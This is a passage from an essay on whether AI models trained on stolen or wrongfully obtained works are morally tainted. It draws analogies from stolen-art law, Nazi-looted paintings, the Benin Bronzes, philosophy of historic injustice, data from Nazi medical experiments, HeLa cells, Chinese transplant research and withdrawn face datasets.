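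In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had accused. According to the agencies' joint advisory (2026), distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

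China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' allegations as groundless. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused the United States of "a clear double standard" (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The copyright cases suggest a broader charge of inconsistency, since Anthropic has settled claims over pirated books and OpenAI faces similar ones. This limits the principles they can appeal to, though it doesn't make their accusations false. A company that says it is wrong to learn from other people's work without permission condemns much of its own training. It can more consistently say that learning is acceptable but deceiving people to get access isn't. It can then object to fraudulent accounts, but must also accept that downloading pirated books was wrong.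 This position is close to the distinction Judge Alsup drew in *Bartz*, and it gives little reason to reject a correct answer from a distilled model.

The accusers could reply that a distilled model competes directly with the model it learned from, as Ross's search engine competed with Westlaw. Chatbots trained on novels do differ in this respect, because few people use one as a substitute for a particular novel. But the argument is less convincing as a reply to illustrators, who may lose commissions to models trained on their pictures.

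It is also unclear how much the accused companies' models owe to distillation. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the rival's outputs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't show how large a role distillation plays in China's wider AI sector. The number of exchanges is a poor measure, since distillation can work with very few examples. The US agencies say distillation shortens development and lowers costs. If the companies would have reached the same abilities later on their own, distillation gave them a head start, and a temporary remedy like the ten-year ban on TianRui's railway wheels would fit better than a permanent one.

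The rival's model may itself have learned from stolen works. To measure how much the new model depends on those works, someone would have to retrain the rival's model without them, have it produce a new set of outputs, and retrain the new model on those outputs. For a medical answer that the rival's model would have given without the stolen works, the measured dependence would probably still be close to zero. But the new model could reproduce an artist's style, because it can learn the style from the rival model's imitations without being trained on any of the artist's pictures.

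## Stolen art and art made by wrongful means

A model that learns an artist's style from a rival's imitations is a couple of steps removed from the artist's own pictures. Stolen paintings also tend to change hands several times before anyone objects, and lawyers have argued for centuries about what rights the last buyer has.

Collectors and curators discuss such questions as matters of provenance, the documented history of an object's making, ownership and transfer. They debate both who owns a stolen object and whether a work is worse because of how it was made. These questions are separate. Looting a Pissarro doesn't make it a worse painting, and a director who humiliated an actor to get a scene may still own the film outright. People who call an AI picture stolen are often objecting to how it was made, even though the word suggests a dispute over ownership.

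### What a thief can sell

Merryman (2015), in *The Good Faith Acquisition of Stolen Art*, calls the usual dispute the "Eternal Triangle". A owns something valuable, B steals it, and C buys it in good faith. By the time anyone sues, B has usually disappeared, so a judge has to decide which of two innocent people loses.

In the United States, A normally gets the object back and owes C nothing. The traditional reason is the maxim *nemo dat quod non habet*, that nobody can give what they don't have. A thief doesn't acquire legal title to a painting, so he has no title to sell. In 1946 Edward Elicofon, a Brooklyn lawyer, bought two paintings from an American serviceman. They turned out to be Dürers stolen from a German castle the year before, and a federal court later sent them back to a museum in Weimar. Merryman calls the maxim "more a way of stating a conclusion than a reason supporting it".

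Many countries with civil law systems, which descend from Roman law, give C more protection. In Italy a buyer in good faith becomes the owner at once. Merryman describes a case in which thieves took Japanese works of art from an English collection to Italy, where a collector bought them in good faith and later sent them to Christie's in London. The English owner sued and lost because Italian law governed the sale. Germany protects someone who buys at a public auction, and in Switzerland the owner may have to refund what such a buyer paid.

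Even English law, which starts from *nemo dat* (no one can transfer title they don't have), limits the original owner's claim. According to RICS, a professional body for surveyors, a judge has held that the claim ends six years after a good-faith purchase, and that a later buyer is then safe even if he knows about the theft. Klerman and Shortland observe that every legal system has some way for later holders to gain full title.

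Some lawyers, such as Roodt and Carey Miller (2013), use the term *vitium reale* for an inherent taint or defect in the title to a thing. The defect is in the holder's title, so it disappears when a stolen painting is returned to its owner, although the theft remains part of the painting's history. In this debate, then, "tainted" means that somebody else has a better claim to the object. An artist might have such a claim to an AI output that nearly copies her picture, but nobody has one to a correct medical answer.

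The usual argument for protecting C is that trade would slow down if every buyer had to investigate the seller's title. Merryman thinks this argument is weak for art, because serious buyers already look into a work's history. It is much stronger for a model's outputs, since a user may receive dozens of answers a day and can't trace any of them. A developer buying a dataset is more like a serious art buyer, because it has time to ask where the data came from.

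### A Pissarro in Madrid

*Cassirer v. Thyssen-Bornemisza Collection Foundation* shows how much can depend on the choice between these rules. Lilly Neubauer, a Jewish woman in Berlin, owned Camille Pissarro's painting of the Rue Saint-Honoré in the rain. In 1939 a dealer acting for the Nazi government made her sell it for 900 Reichsmarks to get an exit visa, and the money went into an account she could not use. After the war she believed the painting was lost, and in 1958 she accepted 120,000 Deutschmarks from West Germany as compensation.

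In fact the painting had gone to California and then to a collector in St. Louis. Baron Thyssen-Bornemisza bought it in 1976, and a foundation controlled by the Spanish state bought his collection in 1993 and hung the painting in Madrid. Neubauer's heir, Claude Cassirer, learned in 2000 that it was there and later sued in California.

In *Cassirer v. Thyssen-Bornemisza Collection Foundation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether a museum owned a painting that the Nazis had stolen. Nobody disputes the theft. Under the Spanish Civil Code, someone who possesses an object in good faith for three years becomes its owner, whereas in California a thief can't pass good title to anyone. The court decided that Spanish law applied and that the museum owned the painting. Judge Consuelo Callahan agreed with the result but wrote that it conflicted with her moral compass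 and that Spain should have given the painting up voluntarily.

California then passed a law in 2024 requiring judges to apply Californian law to residents' claims for stolen art in museums, and in March 2025 the US Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's decision. Lufkin's *Challenges mounting to US laws enacted to aid recovery of Nazi-looted art* (2026) reports that Congress has barred holders of Nazi-looted art from using the passage of time as a defence since April 2026, including in pending cases. Spain's government still supports the museum's title, according to Economía Digital's *El Gobierno defiende al Thyssen* (2026). Libertad Digital's *El Thyssen, a punto de perder una de sus joyas* (2026) reports that the trial judge cancelled a hearing in October 2026 and chose to rule on the written arguments, but had not ruled by the end of that month.

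There was a theft under both legal systems, but they differ on how long it should count against an innocent holder. Callahan's opinion also distinguishes whether a museum may lawfully keep a painting from whether it ought to. A developer that wins on fair use could likewise be criticized for conduct that was lawful but wrong.

Governments have tried to fill that gap with promises that aren't legally binding. The Washington Principles, which 44 states endorsed in 1998, ask countries to identify art that the Nazis confiscated, open their archives, and reach a "just and fair solution" with the owners or their heirs. That solution may vary with the facts. The 2024 Best Practices favor the heirs more. They make restitution the primary solution, treat many sales by persecuted people between 1933 and 1945 as involuntary, and say that the present holder shouldn't ask the heirs to repay the purchase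 price. They also ask countries to consider exceptions to time limits and to the protection of good-faith buyers.

Campfens (2025), in *Best Practices for the Washington Conference Principles on Nazi-Confiscated Art*, reports that 32 countries had endorsed the Best Practices by April 2025, but only five of the 47 countries behind the older commitments have set up commissions to hear claims. She worries that private owners may cooperate less because the Best Practices don't address the rights of good-faith holders. Masurovsky (2026), in *Restitution vs. Washington Principles*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the 1998 Principles were only meant to help museums settle or dismiss claims.

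French courts have been less favorable to buyers. Campfens describes an American couple who paid $800,000 in 1995 for another Pissarro, which the Nazis had confiscated in Paris in 1943. The courts treated the confiscation as void under a special post-war law, so the couple had to return the painting even though they had known nothing of its past. Noce (2026) reports in *French court orders restitution of Pissarro painting sold at Sotheby’s* that in November 2026 a French court ordered the return of a third Pissarro and tried to cancel its sale at Sotheby's in London two years earlier.

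### The Benin Bronzes

In 1897 British forces sacked Benin City, in what is now Nigeria, in retaliation for the killing of seven British officials. They took more than 5,000 brass castings and ivory carvings, now known as the Benin Bronzes. Guilds had made them for the royal court over several centuries.

Several museums have given up some of their Benin bronzes in recent years. Germany transferred ownership of more than 1,000 in 2022, and the Netherlands returned 119 in 2025. Cambridge University transferred ownership of 116 in February 2026 (Museums Association, *Cambridge University transfers ownership of 116 Benin bronzes to Nigeria*, 2026). Three Swiss museums returned 18 in June (Euronews, *Switzerland returns 18 looted Benin Bronzes to Nigeria*, 2026), and Sweden handed over 39 at a ceremony in Lagos in November (Boztas, *Swedish museums restitute objects to Nigeria and Bolivia*, 2026).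 The British Museum has the largest collection, about 900. A 1963 act of Parliament restricts what it can give away, and its director has said he won't press for a change.

Seventeen of the Cambridge pieces are staying at the university's museum on loan. Visitors see the same bronzes as before, but Nigeria now has the right to decide what happens to them. This arrangement makes sense if the objection was that the wrong people controlled the bronzes, but not if it was to displaying or looking at looted objects. Similarly, a developer that pays authors for a licence after training on their work leaves the model unchanged, but the deal might still satisfy authors who wanted a say and a fee.

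It isn't always clear who should get the objects. Obiora's *Traditional Institutions and Cultural Heritage Law* (2025) reports that Jesus College, Cambridge, which returned a bronze cockerel in 2021, resolved to give up ownership of it to the Oba, the traditional ruler of Benin. The university's museum dealt with a Nigerian federal commission instead. Nigeria's president had recognised the Oba as the owner of the bronzes in 2023, and according to Phillips's *Mixed progress for looted treasure*, the museum's director said the resulting confusion largely explained the long delay. This dispute involves three parties and objects made by one identifiable kingdom, whereas the claimants to a scraped dataset could number in the millions, and many would be impossible to find.

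### Whether an old injustice can expire

The best-known philosophical case for giving things back comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick held that a person is entitled to something if they acquired it justly when nobody owned it, or received it by a just transfer from someone who was entitled to it. He called this a historical principle and contrasted it with theories that judge a distribution by its pattern at one moment. The puzzle of the two identical pictures therefore also arises for property. On his view, two towns could have the same distribution of houses and money, but one could be unjust because its rich residents are the heirs of thieves.

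Nozick's principle doesn't support the inheritance view, because it is about who is entitled to a thing and doesn't imply any defect in the thing. When someone has acquired a holding unjustly, his remedy is to estimate what would have happened without the injustice and move people towards that outcome. In the case of the thousand stolen works, the developer would most likely have paid for them or trained without them. Neither alternative leads to destroying the model, and in both the patient probably gets the same medical answer.

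In *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), Jeremy Waldron doubted that anyone can work out such counterfactuals over long periods. Neubauer might have kept her Pissarro, sold it in 1950 or left it to a museum, and there may be no fact about which she would have chosen. Waldron also argued that a change in circumstances can supersede an injustice, making a holding just even though someone first took it wrongly.

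Waldron imagined groups living on a savanna, each with its own waterhole. Out of greed, one group forces its way into another's waterhole, which is unjust. Then every other waterhole dries up. The intruders would now be entitled to share the water even if they had never invaded, so their continued use is no longer unjust. He was thinking mainly of land that colonists took from indigenous peoples, on which millions of other people now live.

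The argument applies poorly to most looted art, because people in Madrid don't need a Pissarro the way they need water. Waldron allowed that claims to religiously significant things may last longer than claims to things of mainly economic value, since people can find a new livelihood more easily than they can replace a sacred site. This strengthens the claim to the Benin bronzes, many of which came from royal altars. Waldron's critics also worry that a holder who expects the injustice to expire has a reason to stall.

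AI developers may one day have a good supersession argument, if hospitals and schools come to depend on a model first trained on stolen books. But although Waldron's intruders gain a right to drink, it doesn't follow that they may sell the water back to the group they invaded. Similarly, patients' need for a model is a reason to keep it running, but it doesn't entitle the developer to all the profits. The argument is weaker if the developer encouraged the dependence after learning of the theft.

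### Wine from stolen grapes

All of this concerns objects that stay the same while they change hands. Roman lawyers also argued about who owned a new thing made from another person's property, a problem known as specification. The standard example was a man who pressed someone else's grapes into wine.

When someone made wine from another person's grapes, Roman jurists of the Sabinian school gave the wine to the owner of the grapes, because it couldn't exist without them. The Proculian school gave it to the maker, because the wine was a new thing that had never belonged to anybody. A thief who got to keep the wine could still be sued for the theft. In the sixth century the emperor Justinian adopted a compromise. The new thing belonged to the owner of the material if it could be turned back into that material, as a bronze vase can be melted down, and to the maker if it couldn't, as with wine.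 A maker who had supplied part of the material also kept the product.

American judges came to care more about value. In *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871), Wetherbee had cut timber on Green's land, believing he had permission, and made it into barrel hoops. He offered to prove that the standing timber had been worth about $25 and the hoops nearly $700. The Michigan Supreme Court gave more weight to how much each side had contributed than to whether the wood was still recognisable. If Wetherbee had acted in good faith, he could keep the hoops and pay Green for the loss. This protection did not extend to deliberate wrongdoers, and in *Silsbury v. McCoon* (1850), New York's highest court had held that whiskey distilled from knowingly stolen corn belonged to the corn's owner.

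These rules are about physical goods, but they can be applied to a model by analogy. Justinian would let the developer keep the model on both grounds, because nobody can turn the weights back into a million works and the developer supplied 99.9% of the material lawfully. A memorised picture is an exception because a user can extract it, much as the bronze can be recovered from the vase.

Under *Wetherbee*, the outcome would depend on whether the developer honestly believed its data was licensed. If it did, its case would be even stronger than Wetherbee's, because Green's timber accounted for about 3.6% of the value of the hoops, while $100,000 worth of stolen data accounts for 0.1% of the value of a $100 million model. But under the New York rule a knowing thief would lose the whole model, and a thousand authors would own something made almost entirely from other people's licensed work. That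 seems wrong, and it suggests that ownership of a model shouldn't depend on rules designed for a barrel of whiskey.

A more basic doubt is whether a model is like wine at all. If a burglar steals a French grammar book from a bookshop and learns French from it, the shop can demand the book back, or its price. But it doesn't own his French, and the sentences he speaks aren't stolen goods.

In some ways a model is more like the burglar's French. An author whose book was copied has lost a fee and perhaps some readers, but still has the book, while the owner of the grapes no longer has them. What a model gets from most works is also closer to general competence than to raw material. But people leave the burglar's French alone partly because they can't remove it without damaging him, and because a person's mind isn't an asset for a court to divide up. Developers sell weights, copy them and borrow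 money against them, and a court can order their deletion without harming anyone's mind. The weights are therefore enough like the wine for it to matter legally who profits from them. The medical answer itself is more like the burglar's sentence in the café.

### Works that are worse for how someone made them

The metal in many of the Benin Bronzes may have come from the slave trade, long before the British looted them. In 2023 Tobias Skowronek and colleagues reported in *PLOS ONE* that it closely matched the metal of manillas, brass rings cast in the German Rhineland that Portuguese traders used as currency in West Africa, including to buy enslaved people. The Restitution Study Group, an American organisation, argues that the descendants of those people also have a claim to the bronzes. Returning a bronze to Nigeria corrects the looting but doesn't change the fact that its metal may have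 been exchanged for people, and an objection to that exchange concerns how the bronze was made.

Most philosophers who judge art ethically look at what a work expresses. Ted Nannicelli, in *Artistic Creation and Ethical Criticism* (2020), argues that they have neglected the process of making art, and that a work can be ethically flawed because of how the artist made it. Ordinary viewers often reason like this. Someone who learns that a director had a horse killed for a battle scene may think worse of the film as well as the director, even if the scene is meant to show that war is cruel.

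Autonomists separate ethical value from artistic value. Radical autonomism implies that moral judgments of art make no sense. In 1998, James Anderson and Jeffrey Dean defended a moderate version, on which people can morally criticise a work but a moral flaw is never, as such, an aesthetic one. A moderate autonomist can agree with Nannicelli that killing the horse was wrong, and even that it makes the film ethically flawed, but still deny that it makes the film worse as a work of art.

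Berys Gaut rejects this separation in *Art, Emotion and Ethics* (2007). He defends ethicism, the view that a work is aesthetically flawed insofar as it manifests ethically bad attitudes. His main argument is that works prescribe responses to their audience, and a work fails in one of its aims if the response it prescribes is unmerited. For example, a comedy might prescribe amusement at torture, which doesn't merit it. Gaut judges the attitude in the finished work, so by his test a gentle film isn't flawed just because a bully directed it.

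*Last Tango in Paris* (1972) is a hard case for all of them. Director Bernardo Bertolucci and star Marlon Brando planned a detail of a simulated rape scene without telling Maria Schneider, who was 19. Bertolucci said decades later that he had wanted her reaction as a girl, not as an actress. Schneider said she felt humiliated and that her tears were real.

Nannicelli's approach gives the most direct grounds for condemning the scene, because Bertolucci wronged Schneider in making it. An autonomist can condemn what he did to her and still admire the result. Gaut would judge the scene by the film's attitude to what it shows, and that attitude might have been the same if Schneider had known everything and acted the distress. A follower of Gaut could reply that putting her real humiliation on screen expresses contempt for her. This is plausible for *Last Tango*, where viewers watch the wrong happen,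 but it wouldn't work if the director had bullied a lighting technician viewers never see.

Suppose the model trained on a thousand stolen works produces a picture of a meadow that resembles no training picture. Under ethicism, nothing is wrong with the picture, since it expresses no bad attitude to anyone, and an autonomist has no artistic complaint based on the theft. Of the three positions, only Nannicelli's could justify judging it differently from an identical picture by a model trained only on licensed works.

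Whether the use of stolen art to train a model makes its pictures ethically flawed depends on what counts as making a picture. Bertolucci deceived Maria Schneider in order to shoot a particular scene in *Last Tango in Paris*. A developer who trains an image model on stolen works copies them before anyone has thought of asking it for, say, a meadow, and for no particular picture. The theft therefore seems to be part of making the tool. Similarly, a painter who learned anatomy from a stolen textbook has done something wrong, but it would be odd to call every figure she later paints ethically flawed. The case would be different if someone retrained a model on one artist's stolen pictures to produce more like them, because the theft would then be a step in making those pictures.

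An illustrator could object that the textbook only helped the painter, while the model did all the drawing. That is a fair point about the training data as a whole. But if the model's learning makes the picture, the objection to the meadow depends on how much of that learning came from stolen works, which is probably very little. The illustrator may also feel, as many people would, that the meadow is a smaller achievement than a painted one, but that would apply equally to the licensed model's meadow.

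### Hitler's sweater

Some people will still feel that something is wrong with the meadow. Psychologists have studied a similar feeling, which they call moral contagion, that a physical object carries traces of the people who have owned or touched it.

In 1986 Paul Rozin, Linda Millman and Carol Nemeroff reported that people found a laundered shirt less desirable if someone they disliked had once worn it. Nemeroff and Rozin later asked people to imagine wearing a sweater that had belonged to various owners, including Hitler. Washing the sweater tended to reduce their reluctance less when its owner was evil than when he had been ill, so fear of germs can't fully explain it. Contact with a previous owner can also make an object more appealing. George Newman, Gil Diesendruck and Paul Bloom found in 2011 that people were less keen to buy an admired celebrity's sweater if someone had sterilised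 it.

The experiments closest to the case of wrongfully acquired data are about stolen money. In *Dirty Money* (2017), Arber Tasimi and Susan Gelman found across several experiments that people said they were less likely to want money if it had been stolen. Worry about the consequences of accepting the money didn't seem to be the only reason. People also said they would give such money away, as if a good deed could make up for the theft. These are mostly reports about imagined choices, and people might be less reluctant to take real money.

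These findings probably explain part of the intuition about AI. In contagion, the amount of contact matters little, so one brief contact can be enough to spoil an object. Many people react to a single stolen file in a training set as if it had spoiled everything the model makes. But the file never physically touches the model's output the way Hitler touched his sweater. If contagion explains this reaction, people must be extending it from physical contact to influence, which these experiments didn't test.

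Someone who holds the separation view might use the research to dismiss the intuition altogether, arguing that people feel taint wherever there has been contact, that contact by itself has no moral importance, and that the feeling is therefore no evidence of a real wrong. This argument is strong against someone who would refuse a sterilised sweater and can give no further reason, but weak against the Cassirers, who also care about an object's past but can point to a theft and to a museum that won't return the painting.

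One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the developer has paid every artist, the artists have forgiven it, and nobody stands to gain from another theft. If a person's objection to the meadow then disappears, it was probably about the artists or incentives. If the objection is as strong as before, it looks much more like the reaction to the sweater.

Newman and Bloom argued in 2012 that people value an original painting above a perfect duplicate partly because it records a unique creative act and partly because the artist touched it. Anyone who would pay more for the canvas that Pissarro handled than for such a copy is letting history they can't see affect what the object is worth to them, so they can't consistently call it superstition when others let a theft do the same.

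## Findings from abusive research

Two researchers can discover the same fact, one through honest work and the other by torturing prisoners, and nobody could tell from the fact itself who had found it. A fact is unlike a painting in this way, since people can value a painting for who touched it because there is only one. Since the Second World War, doctors have argued about whether they may use knowledge gained by wronging people. That debate is probably the closest precedent for a correct medical answer from a model trained on stolen works.

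### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false merely by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Such an origin is no reason to reject a theory that later experiments support, though a daydream is a poor reason to believe one.

The way findings were obtained can still be evidence about their reliability. For example, it is reasonable to distrust a drug trial because the investigator invented some of the patients. The *New England Journal of Medicine* went further about the Nazi experiments, calling them such a gross violation of human standards that they were "not to be trusted at all", as quoted in *Nazi science* (1991), a letter to the journal's editor. That argument needs another premise, perhaps that people willing to murder their subjects would also falsify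 their results. The Conversation's *Is it ethical to use data from Nazi medical experiments?* argues that unethical research does not inevitably produce bad data, because bad data come from poor design and analysis, and a cruel scientist can still do both carefully.

The fallacy also concerns only truth. A doctor who knows that a finding is true still has to decide whether to use it, cite it, or credit its author. Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, point out that "unethical data" is shorthand, since people condemn the act of using the data rather than the data itself. A defender of the separation view therefore can't win the argument just by pointing out that a finding is true.

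### Freezing experiments at Dachau

During the Second World War, the German air force wanted to know how long pilots shot down over the North Sea would survive and how to revive them. At the Dachau concentration camp, Sigmund Rascher and other doctors put about 300 prisoners in tanks of ice water and recorded their temperatures. Between 80 and 90 of them died. Leo Alexander, a US Army doctor, described the captured records in a 1946 report, and scientists cited the results for decades, often without mentioning how the Nazis had obtained them.

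In *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments*, Cohen describes two researchers who wanted to use Nazi hypothermia data. John Hayward, a Canadian biologist, used Rascher's cooling curve to estimate how long survival suits would protect people in near-fatal cold. He said he would rather not rely on it, but that there would be "no other in an ethical world". Robert Pozos ran a hypothermia laboratory in Minnesota and would not cool his volunteers below 36 degrees. He planned to publish an analysis of the Dachau records, but Arnold Relman, the editor of the *New England Journal*, refused to print it.

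In 1984 Kristine Moe asked scientists, ethicists and Holocaust scholars what to do with data from Nazi experiments and found no agreement. She proposed that scientists use the data only if it was clearly valid, no other source existed, and they acknowledged the horror behind it.

The surgeon Robert Berger then tested the first of these conditions in *Nazi Science* (1990). He went through the Dachau records and found critical shortcomings in their content and credibility. The doctors had worked without an orderly protocol, their report was full of inconsistencies, and there was evidence that they had falsified data. The prisoners were also starved and had little body fat, so they were a poor guide to how a healthy fisherman would cool. The Conversation's article still describes some of the data as sound enough to be useful, but Berger's criticisms are much more specific.

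Some of the findings weren't new either. Writers often credit Rascher with discovering that rapid rewarming works best. According to Pozos's *Nazi Hypothermia Research*, a German colleague had already shown this with guinea pigs, and a Russian scientist had reported it in 1894. Anyone recommending rapid rewarming could therefore have cited a source that involved no prisoners. These sources wouldn't have helped Hayward, who needed to know how people cool at temperatures that kill them.

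No authority ever made a general decision about the data. Relman kept Pozos's analysis out of one journal, Hayward went on using the curve, and Pozos concluded in 1992 that scientists should have access to the data but shouldn't cite it. The data continued to have influence after Berger's criticism. *Is prehospital use of active external warming dangerous for patients*, a systematic review, traces back to Dachau part of a long-running worry about warming patients before they reach hospital. The doctors there suggested that a continuing fall in body temperature might cause dangerous heart rhythms, and many later papers warned against active warming.

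### The Pernkopf atlas

Eduard Pernkopf's anatomical atlas is widely recognized for its quality, and its artists painted dissected bodies in extraordinary detail. Pernkopf, a committed Nazi, became dean of the Vienna medical school in 1938. A university inquiry later found that his institute had received the bodies of at least 1,377 executed people during the Nazi period. The inquiry couldn't identify the people shown in most of the pictures.

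In 1997 the University of Vienna wrote to libraries that owned the atlas, warning that it might depict victims of the regime. The university left each library to decide "whether and in what way" to use it. *Body of evidence* describes one medical library that moved its copies from the lending shelves to its history collection, and whose staff later built a seminar for medical students around them. The publisher stopped printing the atlas.

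Some surgeons kept using the atlas because they found it showed small nerves better than any modern book. Susan Mackinnon, a nerve surgeon in St. Louis, and her colleagues surveyed others in the field, and 182 replied. About 13% were using the atlas at the time. After reading about its history, 69% said they were comfortable using it, 15% said they were not, and the rest were undecided. The survey is good evidence that surgeons find the atlas useful, but because they benefit from it, their comfort is weak evidence that using it is ethical.

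Mackinnon also wanted an answer from someone closer to the victims. Joseph Polak, a rabbi who had survived the camps as a child, answered in a 2017 ruling known as the Vienna Protocol. Jewish law puts saving a life above almost every other duty. Polak concluded that a surgeon may use the pictures to help a patient, provided the surgeon discloses what they are. Mackinnon has since written that doctors have "an enduring moral duty to recount history", as quoted in a George Washington University library post.

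### Henrietta Lacks's cells

In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cervical cancer, without her knowledge. She died that year. Her cells, called HeLa, kept dividing in the laboratory as no human cells had before, and researchers used them to develop the polio vaccine and much else. Doctors at the time often took tissue without asking, so taking hers was a less blatant wrong than the other three cases, but not a trivial one.

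Henrietta Lacks's family isn't asking laboratories to destroy the cells. In 2013, after researchers published the HeLa genome without asking the family, relatives agreed with the US National Institutes of Health that scientists could apply to see it, and some relatives joined the committee that reviews the applications. The family's lawsuits seek money from companies for unjust enrichment. In Maryland, that claim requires that Lacks conferred a benefit on the company, that the company knew about it, and that keeping it would be unfair.

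Ultragenyx, which uses the cells to develop gene therapies, says the family has sued the wrong defendant. Johns Hopkins gave the cells away for free, the family waited decades to sue, and the company says it has never sold a consumer product made from them. But ABA Journal's *Judge allows unjust enrichment suit for use of cancer patient's immortal cells* reports that a federal judge let the case go ahead. A legal scholar who has filed briefs in the litigation told Law360 in *Henrietta Lacks Family Still Seeks Justice For Immortal Cells* (2024) that a company could be liable even if someone else originally harmed Lacks.

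Henrietta Lacks's estate settled with Thermo Fisher in 2023 and with Novartis in February 2026. In March, Insurance Journal's *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman's Cells in Drug Research* (2026) reported a third settlement, with Viatris. *Henrietta Lacks*, a page by Seeger Weiss, one of the law firms involved, lists the Ultragenyx case as still active. All three settlements are confidential, so they don't establish that a company owes anything for a wrong someone else committed.

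### Organs from executed prisoners

The practice in the transplant case may not have ended. According to *Human rights violations in organ procurement practice in China*, more than 90% of the organs that Chinese surgeons transplanted before 2010 came from prisoners. Officials announced in December 2014 that this would stop, and Allison, Caplan and colleagues (2015) note in *Historical development and current status of organ procurement from death-row prisoners* that many doctors abroad believed it had stopped. But China didn't change its law, which still allowed the use of prisoners' organs with consent, even though consent means little from someone awaiting execution.

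In 2019 Wendy Rogers and colleagues reviewed 445 studies covering more than 85,000 transplants in China. About 92% of the papers didn't say whether the organs came from executed prisoners, and 99% didn't say that the donors had consented. Rogers and her colleagues called on journals to retract the papers pending investigation.

In July 2019 the journal *PLOS ONE* retracted a study of liver transplants from 2004 to 2008. *Retraction* (2019) reports that the researchers had admitted that most organs transplanted at their hospital in those years came from executed prisoners, and that they produced no proof of ethical approval. Another team insisted that all the organs in its liver study were voluntary donations but had no documents to prove it, and the journal withdrew that paper too in a second *Retraction* (2019). The stated grounds were the missing approval, poor reporting and unresolved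 concerns about the donors, but the survival figures may still be right.

*Nobel Peace Prize nomination for Doctors Against Forced Organ Harvesting (DAFOH)*, an article supporting one campaign group, argues that sanctions such as refusing to publish Chinese transplant research contributed substantially to reform. This is hard to check because Israel and Spain were also changing their laws to stop patients travelling to China for organs. Hospitals earn money from transplants whether or not anyone publishes the results, and authors had other places to publish. *A 10-year follow up of publishing ethics in China* reports that many Chinese journals in 2008 were willing to print transplant studies without assurances about consent.

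### Five conditions and their difficulties

Moe's three conditions recur in most later proposals. Two more come from the other disputes. The victims or their representatives must have a say, and using the finding must not encourage anyone to repeat the wrong. Each condition has a serious difficulty.

The requirement that a finding be valid is hard to reconcile with the requirement that no clean alternative exists. Scientists normally confirm a result by repeating the experiment. Nobody may repeat the Dachau experiments, and if an ethical study could confirm the result, scientists could cite that study instead. Hayward could partly get around this problem because the general shape of Rascher's curve matched what scientists knew about milder cooling. This gives some support to the curve at lower temperatures, but it can't make up for falsified records.

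The more monstrous an experiment, the less likely it is that anyone can get the same data ethically, so a rule that permits abusive data only when there is no clean alternative is most likely to permit data from the worst research. It also tempts people to stop looking for alternatives. In the late 1980s, scientists working on air pollution rules for the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed using Nazi data on phosgene, a poison gas tested on 52 French prisoners, four of whom died. Twenty-two of the agency's scientists protested, and its head, Lee Thomas, refused to use the data. According to Cohen, similar information was available from animal experiments and the medical records of workers exposed by accident. Thomas's decision seems right, but it would have been much harder if the prisoners' data had been the only way to protect people living near the factories.

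The main complaint about disclosure is that it takes very little effort. Fink, in *Reject Nazi Data*, argues that a society that willingly uses such data tacitly endorses how it was obtained, and that the prisoners' suffering should be in vain. A footnote expressing regret doesn't obviously answer his objection, and could make researchers feel comfortable too quickly. But decades of papers citing Dachau without explanation were surely worse. Without disclosure, nobody outside the laboratory can check the other conditions either.

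Giving the victims a say raises the question of who can speak for the dead. Farahani and Janhonen discuss a proposal by the philosopher Quinn, who connects dignity with control over one's life and thinks letting victims' families control the data would restore some dignity. They suggest an institute under UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, where a board including victims' representatives would approve each use. The board would also require a minimum expected benefit to patients, which would rule out cosmetics. The Vienna inquiry identified only eight of the executed people as Jewish by origin, so Polak's ruling, though thoughtful, can't settle what the families of the others would have wanted.

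Rejecting a finding to discourage future abuse deprives patients who did nothing wrong of its benefits. *The 'Ethical' COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives*, which discusses vaccines developed with cell lines of fetal origin, argues that when the benefits are large enough, using the results of past unethical research is not just acceptable but required. This argument is persuasive for the Dachau experiments, because using their results will not lead anyone to repeat them. It is less persuasive for abusive transplant research, where rejecting the findings might still protect future victims. How a finding was obtained therefore matters most while the abuse continues or someone could easily resume it.

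### Face datasets after their withdrawal

Computer scientists faced a similar decision in 2019. Microsoft had built a dataset called MS-Celeb-1M from about 10 million photographs of roughly 100,000 people, collected from the web. Researchers at Duke University had built another, DukeMTMC, by filming thousands of students walking across campus one day in March 2014. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) reports that academics, security contractors and military researchers around the world downloaded the footage. Both datasets disappeared from their official websites in April 2019.

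In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers to see how researchers used datasets, including after some were withdrawn. In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, work published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative 54 times and DukeMTMC 73 times. That suggests more than 600 uses in the year after the withdrawals.

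Most of this use was through derivatives. Other researchers had cleaned or cropped the pictures, labelled them by attributes such as gender or race, or trained models on them, and these derivatives stayed online. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but only three of the 21 code repositories that offered models trained on it kept that restriction. Peng and colleagues quote a programmer who said that more or less everyone assumes such licences don't cover trained models "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did".

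The withdrawals also failed as disclosure. Microsoft said it had removed the dataset "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects, but not through any official channel. A student who found a copy in 2020 might not have learned that anything was wrong. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) concludes that closing a dataset after criticism is often a step backwards, since it leaves the underlying problems in place. Closure also makes the data harder for independent researchers to study. This is a good argument for letting auditors keep access, but not for letting companies continue to train on the data.

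Researchers were still using descendants of MS-Celeb-1M in 2026, though some now say more about where the pictures came from:

- *MSConv* (2025) describes MS1MV3, a cleaned version, as widely used and trains a face recognition model on it.
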